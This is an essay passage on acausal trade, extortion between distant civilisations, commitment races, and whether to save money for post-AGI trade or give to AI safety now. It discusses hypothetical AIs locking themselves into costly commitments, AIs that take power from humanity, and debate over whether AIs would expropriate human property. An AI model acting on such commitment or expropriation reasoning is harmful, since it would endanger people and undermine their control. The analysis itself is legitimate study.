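Acausal trade faces the same objection. For any civilisation that might reward us for filling a galaxy with happy animals, we can imagine another that would punish us for it. We can also imagine a counterpart of the Professor's God that punishes anyone who trades acausally.

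Suppose someone is thinking of spending 1 unit on happy animals. One possible partner, the rewarder, would respond by creating 1,000 units of what she values, and another, the punisher, by destroying 1,000 units. She gives each a 1 per cent chance of existing and, if it exists, a 50 per cent chance of responding as she predicts and otherwise doing nothing. The expected reward is then 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5 units, and so is the expected punishment. The table shows what happens if the two parties differ in one respect.

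| Difference | Expected reward | Expected punishment | Net value of spending 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | −1 |
| The rewarder is twice as likely to exist | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| She is only 10 per cent sure of the punisher's response | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| The punisher is three times as rich | 5 | 15 | −11 |

If there is no difference between the parties, their two demands cancel and she loses her unit. Otherwise, the more likely, better known or richer party determines the outcome.

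When rewards are infinite, expected value doesn't reflect these differences in probability. In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, Duncan imagines an urn with a million marbles, all black except for one white one. One lottery ticket wins if you draw a black marble, and another wins if you draw the white one. The first ticket is obviously better, but if the prize is infinite, both have the same expected value. Duncan therefore treats heaven as an enormous but finite prize, so the choice between two gods depends almost entirely on which is more probable.

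But when the prizes are enormous, very small differences in probability become decisive. If each party could create or destroy a billion units, spending 1 unit would be worthwhile whenever the chance of reward exceeded the chance of punishment by more than one in a billion. Nobody can estimate these chances that precisely. Duncan concludes that people who lack good evidence about God cannot rank the possible gods, so they cannot use the wager to decide what to do. Someone who has merely imagined her trading partners is in the same position.

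### Why some partners are likelier than others

Defenders of Pascal's wager reply that some gods are more probable than others, because a tradition supports them or because a perfect being is a simpler hypothesis than an eccentric one. An acausal trader has better evidence about its possible partners, because civilisations arise through physical processes that we partly understand. Evolution tends to produce creatures that avoid injury, and almost any long-term aim is easier to achieve with more energy and knowledge. Civilisations that want happy animals may be rare, but those that hate such animals enough to punish others for creating them are probably rarer.

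Punishing people also uses resources. A civilisation that doesn't care about happy animals has no reason to punish anyone for creating them, and would give nothing in return. Forethought thinks that most people's values are not directly opposed. If the same is true of civilisations, most rival partners compete for a trader's resources without cancelling each other's offers. If one would return 3 units for happy animals and another would return 2 for paperclips, the trader should create happy animals, and the second offer does not reduce the value of the first.

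Forethought also suggests that civilisations capable of cooperating in this way may tend to value things that are useful for many purposes, such as survival, growth and knowledge. But we can't help a distant civilisation survive or send it knowledge, so we could offer it something only if it had come to value survival or knowledge wherever they occur.

Mistakes about which partners are likely may not average out. A comment on *ECL potential objections and FAQ* points out that agents whose choices are correlated tend to be biased in the same directions. If one overestimates how many civilisations want happy animals, the others probably do too, and they will all make the wrong thing. General evidence therefore answers the many-gods objection well for goods that many kinds of civilisation would value, but it is little help to someone with one particular partner in mind.

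### From rewards to punishments

Someone who cares about what happens in places she will never see can gain from what distant parties do there, but those parties can also hurt her by making things she hates. In the game where each side can give up 1 unit to create 3 for the other, an agent gives if doing so raises her chance of receiving the 3 units by more than a third. Now suppose a distant party will do 3 units of harm to what she values unless she gives up 1. By the same calculation, she gives if doing so lowers the chance of harm by more than a third. As the online essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* observes, extortion and trade have the same payoff structure.

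Some of the obstacles to trade also make her harder to threaten. A distant party would have to know that she exists, what she hates and whether she would give in, and it would need as much information to find her as a friendly partner would. Widely shared values are easier to predict, however, and Forethought notes that a group that coordinates to fund what all its members want may be easier to threaten with something they all dislike.

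Visible wealth could make an agent a more attractive target, because she would have more to hand over. The risk also depends on the kind of wealth. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* gives the example of a man who has a PhD instead of money. Nobody can extort the PhD from him, because it is of no use to anyone else. Someone who saves for acausal trade, however, needs matter and energy that she can turn into whatever a partner wants, and therefore also into whatever a threatener wants. She could make herself safer by committing her galaxies to a fixed purpose, but then she would have less to trade with.

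### Refusing to pay

The usual defence is to ignore threats. Someone who makes threats to gain resources has no reason to threaten an agent who will predictably refuse. Suppose that each threat demands 1 unit of resources, and that the target would lose 20 units if the threatener carried it out. An agent who always gives in, and who faces a threat half the time, can expect to lose 0.5 units. An agent who always refuses can expect to lose only 0.2 units if she suffers the harm 1 per cent of the time, but 1 unit if she suffers it 5 per cent of the time. Refusing is therefore a good policy only if most threateners can predict it and respond to it.

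As in the earlier blackmail case, a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) would give in to a sufficiently credible threat, while an updateless agent could keep refusing. Correlation can also give an agent a reason not to threaten others, because making threats is evidence that similar agents make them too, perhaps against her.

Samin describes a less rigid policy, based on an idea of Yudkowsky's, in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*. Suppose one player proposes how to split 10 dollars, and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. The second player thinks 5 dollars each is fair, but the first offers her 4 and keeps 6. She accepts with a probability slightly below five sixths, so the first player can expect slightly less than 5 dollars and would have done better to offer a fair split. The second player still gets 4 dollars most of the time.

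Similarly, someone facing a threat can give in just rarely enough to make the threat unprofitable. To work out how often that is, she needs to know what the threatener would gain and lose. Samin advises anyone who doesn't know this to simply refuse, which seems right for any threat that a person could imagine today from a distant civilisation.

A commenter objected that if a target hopes to discourage threats by always refusing, the threatener can likewise hope to discourage refusals by carrying out threats whatever the target does. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution even when each side can simulate the other perfectly, and leaves open which side gains when both get better at prediction.

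There is some reason to expect refusal to be more common. Extortion destroys value on the whole, so agents who don't know whether they will be threateners or targets have a shared interest in discouraging it. Each would prefer that the others suffer the consequences of refusing, but this temptation is weaker for agents who reason alike, because one agent's refusal is evidence that the others will refuse too.

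The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* proposes a different defence. An agent gives itself an extra goal, such as preventing the creation of a certain harmless object, so that others will threaten this goal instead of what it originally cared about. Carrying out such a threat does little real harm. But the agent may still pay to prevent it, so this defence does not protect a saver's wealth.

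### Telling a threat from an offer

An agent who wants to accept offers and ignore threats must be able to tell them apart. Accepting an offer would leave her better off than a baseline, and refusing a threat would leave her worse off than it. The baseline in both cases is what would have happened without the proposal.

A commenter on Samin's post gives the example of a bank that tells a borrower to pay the mortgage or lose the house. Repossessing the house is in the bank's interest anyway, even though the warning sounds like a threat, so a borrower who ignored it as a matter of policy would end up homeless. The natural baseline therefore seems to be what each party would do if it simply pursued its own aims. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers this definition but describes an awkward case, in which a law punishes people who fail to help in an emergency. If a selfish person would not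 have helped otherwise, such a law counts as extortion under this definition, even though most people are better off for it.

Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat depends on what the other party would have done if it had never considered you, and distant parties have no shared history that could settle this baseline. Suppose a civilisation will create 3 units of what you value if you give up 1 unit, and will do nothing if you don't. That is an offer. If it will do nothing when you give and 3 units of harm when you don't, that is a threat, even though giving improves the outcome by 3 units in both cases. If it will create 3 units when you give and do 3 units of harm when you don't, you can't say how much of the 6-unit difference is an offer unless you know the baseline. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* includes the comment that without a default, not blowing up your car would count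 as a charitable gift.

The baseline also affects how much each side gets from a bargain. Suppose A and B have 10 units to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution gives them 5 each. If A could destroy 4 units of B's resources when they failed to agree, without losing anything itself, B's disagreement point would fall to −4. The solution would then give A 7 units and B 3, so A would gain 2 units just from being able to do damage.

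*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, by the blogger Diffractor, criticises a related rule because it encourages everyone to invent nastier ways to hurt their opponents. Diffractor would instead base the disagreement point on what each side would choose if talks failed, given what the other would choose. If A had nothing to gain from the destruction itself and would not carry it out, the division would return to 5 each. But many outcomes usually meet this condition, and it is unclear how to choose one or how to extend the rule to larger groups. A commenter adds that parties might alter their own preferences before bargaining to get a better disagreement point. Diffractor regards the problem as unsolved.

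### Commitment races

Even if both sides want to be fair, they could end up in conflict if they commit too early. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, explains the temptation to commit early with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins because the other then has to swerve, but if both do this at the same time, they crash.

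Parties who have no contact can still race to commit first. Being first means committing before learning of the other's commitment, regardless of who acts earlier in time. A party that thinks for longer may discover that the other has already committed to a demand, and may then find it best to give in. Each side therefore has a reason to commit before thinking things through, although both would do better if both took their time. Becoming updateless carries the same risk, since it amounts to making many commitments at once.

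Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide to punish bullies severely. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, while the other sets the limit at the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they learn about each other, they are locked into a war. Their disagreement could be tiny. In the earlier example where A holds 4 units and B holds 1, A gets 5.33 units under the Nash solution and 5.14 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. A war over that 0.19-unit difference could destroy everything both sides stood to gain.

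One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could commit itself just by changing its own code, and might have less reason than people do to worry about its reputation. Another objection is that an AI foolish enough to commit before thinking would be too foolish to do much damage. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but in 2020 he called them one of the most important things to think about. He had once resolved to be updateless himself, and is now glad he couldn't make the resolution binding.

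Samin's policy would remove much of the incentive to race, because it responds to an unfair demand in the same way no matter when the other side committed to it. But it doesn't help if both sides have already made incompatible commitments. *Commitment races are a technical problem*, a post from April 2025, argued that an agent could easily escape the race by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, because he or she now doubted that an agent could think clearly about what to commit to without accidentally imagining the other side in too much detail. The author still hoped the proposal could prevent small disagreements from ending in disaster.

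### How much the danger matters

Forethought doesn't think threats will leave the threatened parties worse off overall than if they had never coordinated. It makes a possible exception for people who mainly want to prevent the worst outcomes, because they bear the risk of threats but benefit less from coordination.

Suppose that being open to trade brings 1,000 units of good, along with a 5 per cent chance that someone carries out a threat that does 2,000 units of harm. Someone who gives good and harm equal weight gains 900 units on average. Someone who thinks that a unit of harm matters a hundred times as much as a unit of good loses 9,000 on average. People who care only about suffering can still gain from trade, as in Oesterheld's example of an agent who trades with an art lover. But trade can at most remove all the suffering that would otherwise have existed, whereas threats could add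 to it.

An earlier Forethought article, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, is more pessimistic. It says that threats may be hard to prevent, and that if nobody prevents them, the future could lose much of its value or even be worse than nothing. The difference between the two assessments shows how little anyone knows about how often threats would be made and carried out.

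Critch, who expects distant civilisations to settle on broadly acceptable norms, thinks it is a mistake to dwell on the worst trades one can imagine. Several people have told him that the subject harmed the mental health of someone they knew, and he blames the way it has been presented. Focusing on one hostile partner also repeats the mistake behind Pascal's wager, because countless other possible partners would want something different. He doubts that the norms most civilisations could agree on would forbid a species from trying to survive, since most existing species want to survive. He does not claim that every civilisation would obey such norms.

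A threat gives someone a reason to comply only if the threatener's behaviour depends on whether they comply. Nobody alive today can predict a distant civilisation well enough to have grounds for believing that any particular threat meets this condition, so people have no reason to act on threats they imagine. Threats could become a practical problem for much more capable successors who control galaxies and can make such predictions.

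## Whether to save money now for trades later

Even if acausal trade works and threats don't ruin it, the fifth premise could still be false. Money saved for trades after AGI does nothing in the meantime, and the years before AGI may be when money can do the most. A saver who cares about the far future therefore has to compare saving with the main alternative, paying for work that makes AGI less likely to end in disaster.

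### One million dollars, saved or given

Kokotajlo argues against saving, partly because savers will face so much competition. A commenter agreed with much of his argument but thought he had overstated the competition, and estimated what a million dollars could do if saved or if spent now.

A million dollars is $2 \times 10^{-9}$ of the world's 500 trillion dollars of wealth. The commenter guessed that good investments would raise this share and the risk of confiscation would lower it, leaving it about the same. The money's owner might still have more influence over distant space than her share suggests. People devote less than 3 per cent of income to broadly altruistic causes, and hardly any of that to the far future. Someone who cares about distant galaxies could therefore offer the majority her claims on Earth in return for their claims on the rest of space. The commenter thought such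 trades could multiply her influence by more than ten. If they multiplied it by ten, her million dollars would buy $2 \times 10^{-8}$ of the future.

For giving, the commenter assumed that donors would spend about 10 billion dollars on AI safety in time to affect the outcome. A further 10 billion might then cut the risk of an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, by one percentage point. A million dollars is a ten-thousandth of that sum, so it would cut the risk by 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million. The commenter mistakenly wrote this as "10e-6", which strictly means ten in a million, but used the right figure to conclude that giving is about 100 times better than saving. That conclusion also depends on rounding the value of saving down to $10^{-8}$. Without the rounding, giving is 50 times better.

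The comparison assumes that a one-in-a-million chance of rescuing the whole future is worth as much as control over a millionth of it. The table keeps that assumption and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Saving | Giving | Giving divided by saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 50 |
| No bargains with the majority | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 500 |
| Even chance of losing the savings | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 100 |
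| Saver's share of wealth grows tenfold | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 5 |
| Saver's share grows a hundredfold | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 0.5 |
| $10 billion cuts the risk by 0.1 points | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ | $10^{-7}$ | 5 |
| $10 billion cuts the risk by 0.01 points | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ | $10^{-8}$ | 0.5 |

The effect of safety spending is the least certain input because nobody can measure it. Saving would be better than giving if $10 billion cut the risk by less than 0.02 percentage points. Two smaller errors together could also reverse the result. If the saver's share grew tenfold and $10 billion cut the risk by only 0.1 points, saving would be twice as good as giving. The commenter accepted that giving is better on the original numbers but thought people with other reasonable inputs could conclude the opposite.

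Whether to save may also depend on how much other donors give. If the benefit of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending, donors would have to spend about 500 billion dollars, 50 times the assumed 10 billion, before spending another million did as little good as saving it. A single donor with a million dollars can ignore this effect, unlike a foundation with tens of billions.

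### Waiting for the intelligence explosion

The largest donors face a more complicated choice, because they can also wait and give later. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast conversation about early-stage research, MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, a period when AI speeds up AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. They think someone who invests in anticipation of this period could plausibly multiply their money by 10 to 100, because markets don't seem to expect it. By then, charities could also use AI workers for jobs they now struggle to fill.

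MacAskill and Davidson want to spend the money during the transition, whereas a saver interested in acausal trade wants to have it afterwards. High returns help both, but the trader gains only if her wealth grows faster than the world's. If her wealth grows tenfold while the world's grows fivefold, her share only doubles, so the advantage of giving falls from 50 to 25.

Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, reports that MacAskill's draft has a large donor giving about 5 per cent of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, and argues for 30 to 50 per cent instead. The main reason is that later donors already hold their wealth in AI companies. A donor with a billion dollars might provide half of this year's funding. If she waits until she has 10 billion, the 100 billion a year that other donors are expected to give will also have grown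 tenfold, to a trillion, and her share will be about 1 per cent.

This is a better argument against delaying ordinary philanthropy than against saving for trade. The best charitable projects may run out once donors have a trillion dollars a year to spend. Someone with linear preferences can't run out of uses for galaxies, so other donors' wealth matters to her mainly because it raises the price of a galaxy.

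Carol N also points out that new organisations need years to find out what works and earn trust, so gifts today create better opportunities later. MacAskill partly agrees, and worries that his whole case might fail if learning to spend huge sums well takes real-world experience that no amount of AI labour can speed up. Large donors also still have things to buy. Carol N's example is politics, since Americans were set to spend 20 billion dollars on the 2026 elections, and wise leaders would be especially valuable during an intelligence explosion.

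A comment on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* quotes a harsher reply from Zvi Mowshowitz. He expects that by the time the investor gives, humanity will either have lost already or be winning, with plenty of money available and the best opportunities gone. He adds that buying AI shares might speed up the danger the money is meant to reduce, though for a saver with a million dollars that effect is probably tiny. His first point is harder for a philanthropist to answer than for someone who wants to trade acausally, because the acausal trader still has a use for money once humanity is safe.

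Forethought considers the case for waiting much weaker for small donors. Someone with a few thousand dollars can give all of it to the best project she knows and the project could still use more, so she has less to gain from waiting for new projects.

### Why a trade multiplier usually cancels

These sums leave out acausal trade, but including it would not necessarily overturn the factor of 50 in favor of giving now. If trade made each galaxy a thousand times as valuable, that would apply to other people's galaxies as well as the saver's, and a gift that helps humanity keep control of the future helps to preserve all of them.

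The following calculation is original. Let $s$ be the share of future resources that a saver would control, and $d$ the amount by which giving the same money would raise the chance that humanity keeps control. By her values, a unit of resources is worth 1 if she uses it, $v$ if another human owner uses it, and 0 if humanity loses control. Another human owner would otherwise have used the resources she buys, so saving gains her only $s(1 - v)$, while giving gains her $dv$.

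Now suppose that trade multiplies the value to her of her own resources by $T$, and of other human owners' resources by $t$. Saving gains her $s(T - tv)$ and giving gains her $dtv$, so saving is better if

$$\frac{T}{t} > v\left(1 + \frac{d}{s}\right)$$

The two multipliers affect the condition only through their ratio, $T/t$. If trade makes everyone's resources a thousand times as valuable, the ratio is still 1, and the comparison is the same as it would be without trade. With the commenter's inputs, $d/s$ is 50. If other owners use resources half as well as she would, she has to gain more than 25 times as much from trade per galaxy as they do. If they use them a tenth as well, she has to gain about five times as much.

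Correlation with distant agents similarly favors neither saving nor giving, because either decision can be correlated with theirs.

A saver could have a large advantage in trade if most other owners reject acausal reasoning, or if they trade only for things that she doesn't value. She seems less likely to stay better at trading than people who accept the same ideas, because everyone might have superintelligent advisers. Forethought discusses a future in which only a small elite has such advisers. Its members could trade far better than everyone else, but a person with a million dollars can't count on being one of them.

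If she expects other owners to trade badly, she could also spend her money on changing that, for example by funding the work on AI and philosophy that Wei Dai recommends. Suppose trade would multiply the value of her own resources by 1,000, while other owners won't trade at all unless someone persuades them. Saving a million dollars is then worth about $1{,}000 \times 2 \times 10^{-8} = 2 \times 10^{-5}$. If the others use resources half as well as she would, persuading all of them would be worth about 500. So spending the million on persuasion is better if it raises the chance of success by more than one in 25 million. Nobody knows whether it would. A larger multiplier makes both options more valuable, so it doesn't settle the question in favour of saving.

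The assumption that a future without human control is worth nothing may be too pessimistic. MacAskill points out that AIs that took power from humanity would still settle the stars, so AI safety is mostly about who guides the future. If those AIs traded acausally, they might make some of what the saver values because distant partners wanted it. If each unit of resources were worth 0.4 to her when AIs used it and 0.5 when other humans did, a successful gift would gain only 0.1 per unit instead of 0.5, and the advantage of giving would shrink from 50 to 10. If every owner, human or AI, made the same consensus goods, she would have no reason of this kind to save or to give.

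### Whether ownership would last

All of this assumes that a claim someone buys today still counts after AGI. In *Machine intelligence and capital*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano explains why such a claim might matter for a very long time. In the simplest model, this year's resources produce next year's, and whoever controls this year's resources also controls what they produce. He calls the model naive and says it doesn't fit the past. But he thinks there is a good chance that AI will change this, so that the distribution of resources shortly after human-level AI has very long-lasting consequences.

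Yudkowsky ridicules the idea that legal ownership could restrain a superintelligence, comparing it to writing a claim in crayon on an index card and waving it at the sea. The best-developed reply is in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview with a blogger who is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI labs. Assadi wants AIs with lasting goals to have the right to earn wages and own property. He argues that they would then depend on the property system themselves, so they would hesitate to damage it by robbing humans.

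Assadi's main example is Alaska, where all property is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, take everything and share it out, and Alaskans would lose any war over it. The states don't do this because people everywhere would realise they might be next, and would have less reason to work and invest. Assadi also says that when the Bolsheviks confiscated nearly all of Russia's land and factories after 1917, industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent.

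The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects that people who confiscate workers' property lose what those workers would have produced, but humans after AGI would produce nothing. He argues that AIs could therefore take everything from humans without frightening any AI that still did useful work. Assadi answers that today's useful AIs will become obsolete too. Suppose there are three generations of AI, each more capable than the last. The oldest can foresee a day when it, like the humans, has savings but no useful work, so it has a reason to oppose any rule that lets others seize property from those who do no useful work.

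Filan doubts that AIs would see themselves in the same position. They may be much easier to upgrade than humans, since engineers can record an AI's training data and inspect all its neurons. An AI that expects to be upgraded forever has less to fear from such a rule. Assadi replies that people could also exist as digital copies of their brains, which engineers could upgrade in the same way.

Assadi's argument is reasonable, but it works only if AIs think that a rule against humans would endanger them too. They might instead agree to protect all AIs and nobody else. Critics of the idea that property rights will last point out that powerful groups have often robbed rich but powerless minorities while still respecting one another's property.

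The fear of having one's own property taken next also protects savers much less against taxes than against confiscation. The other states tax Alaskans through the federal government, and nobody concludes that property is unsafe. A 90 per cent tax on galaxies could leave the system of property rights intact while reducing a saver's share to a tenth, which would raise the advantage of giving over saving from 50-fold to 500-fold.

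Even an untaxed saver could fall behind AIs, if they can own capital, because some of them will probably reinvest nearly everything they earn. Suppose their wealth grows by 25 per cent a year and a human saver's by 20 per cent. Her wealth would shrink by a third relative to theirs in ten years, without anyone breaking a law. She may also be unable to tell how her investments are doing. *Keeping capital is the challenge* agrees that capital will probably matter more after AGI, but argues that it will keep its value only if investors can still get reliable information.

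### Rewards for people who helped

Acausal reasoning can also be a reason to spend money before AGI. Suppose that whoever holds power after a good transition would give a share of future resources to the people who funded the AI safety work that made it possible. The reward would come too late to cause their donations, but donors who could predict it would have a reason to give, much as a player in Newcomb's problem has a reason to take one box if the predictor rewards one-boxers.

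In an online discussion about how to plan for retirement after AGI, one participant saw about a 70 per cent chance that a civilisation that got through the transition well would spend a decent amount on such rewards. A sceptic replied that this would be more believable if an AI company or a government had ever mentioned paying at a meaningful rate, such as $10^{-8}$ of all reachable resources for each one-in-a-million cut in the risk of doom. At that rate, even if donors removed the whole risk, the rewards would use only 1 per cent of those resources.

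In the earlier estimate, a million dollars buys a one-in-a-million cut. At the sceptic's rate, a donor who gave that much would be rewarded with 200 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, while a saver who kept the million, about two billionths of the world's wealth, would end up with 40. Someone who only wanted galaxies would therefore do better to give the money away if she thought the chance of a reward was above one in five, assuming her savings would otherwise be safe.

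But one in five seems far too high. Past societies have honoured their benefactors with statues and prizes, but have rarely given them or their heirs much property. The scheme also requires both sides to accept a decision theory that few people hold. Supporters answer that the correct theory will be as obvious to much smarter beings as evolution is to us, but intelligence doesn't guarantee good philosophy. Even the correct theory might imply that such rewards give people alive today practically no incentive, and nobody can yet do the mathematics that would settle this.

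Soares's tracking condition raises a further problem. Suppose that humanity has a 50 per cent chance of a good outcome without the rewards, and that the rewards use up 1 per cent of all resources. A policy of paying them is worthwhile only if it changes what donors do enough to raise the chance above 0.5/0.99, or about 50.5 per cent. But most people who give to AI safety today never think about such rewards, and none of them can examine a future ruler closely enough to tell whether it would pay. A ruler that looked back at their gifts would see that they would have given anyway.

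Some future people might still reward donors out of gratitude, which doesn't depend on decision theory. If the chance of payment at the sceptic's rate is 1 per cent, a million-dollar gift brings two galaxies on average. That is a small bonus for someone who already planned to give, but a poor reason to start giving.

### Reasons to hold something back

Saving makes most sense for people with unusual values. If a surviving humanity would use resources less than about 2 per cent as well as the saver would, saving is the better choice even without any advantage in trade. A commenter on Carol N's essay thinks a similar view, the "narrow target" view, explains why MacAskill is more willing to wait. On that view, survival alone secures only a small part of the future's potential value, so aiming for the best futures matters more than preventing extinction.

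A person who holds the narrow-target view might still do better by funding work on AI systems' values before AGI. This is easier if her ideals could win wide support. If she wants something that almost nobody else will ever want, she is unlikely to persuade an AI company to adopt it, and no one else will pay for it later. Owning resources may then be her only way to get it. She should also expect few distant partners to share her aim, but she could still offer to make what they want in exchange for what she wants.

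Another reason to save money is that nobody yet knows whether acausal trade works or what distant partners would want, and AIs that do research may later be able to find out. Forethought suggests using such AIs to advance neglected subjects that need no experiments, such as population ethics. Decision theory seems to be another subject of this kind.

If saving a million dollars until after AGI has a value of 1 when the saver finds no better use for it, giving it away today has a value of 50. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that she will later discover a much better use. That use would need a value of more than 491 to justify waiting. Other owners would also have to neglect it, because if they learned of it and funded it themselves, her money would add little.

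She risks far less by waiting if she can still give the money away during the transition. If a gift at that point would be worth 40, the discovery has to be worth only 140 to justify waiting, which is less than three times as much as giving today. She would have to keep her savings in assets she could sell quickly, and make her discovery before the last chance to influence AI had passed.

Someone saving money for later trades might also change her mind for bad reasons while she waits. To prevent this, Forethought suggests handing the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a written constitution. A constitution that named one cause would protect her current values but stop the foundation from acting on anything new. To keep the option of acausal trade, she could instead write down her aims and let the trustees choose how to pursue them.
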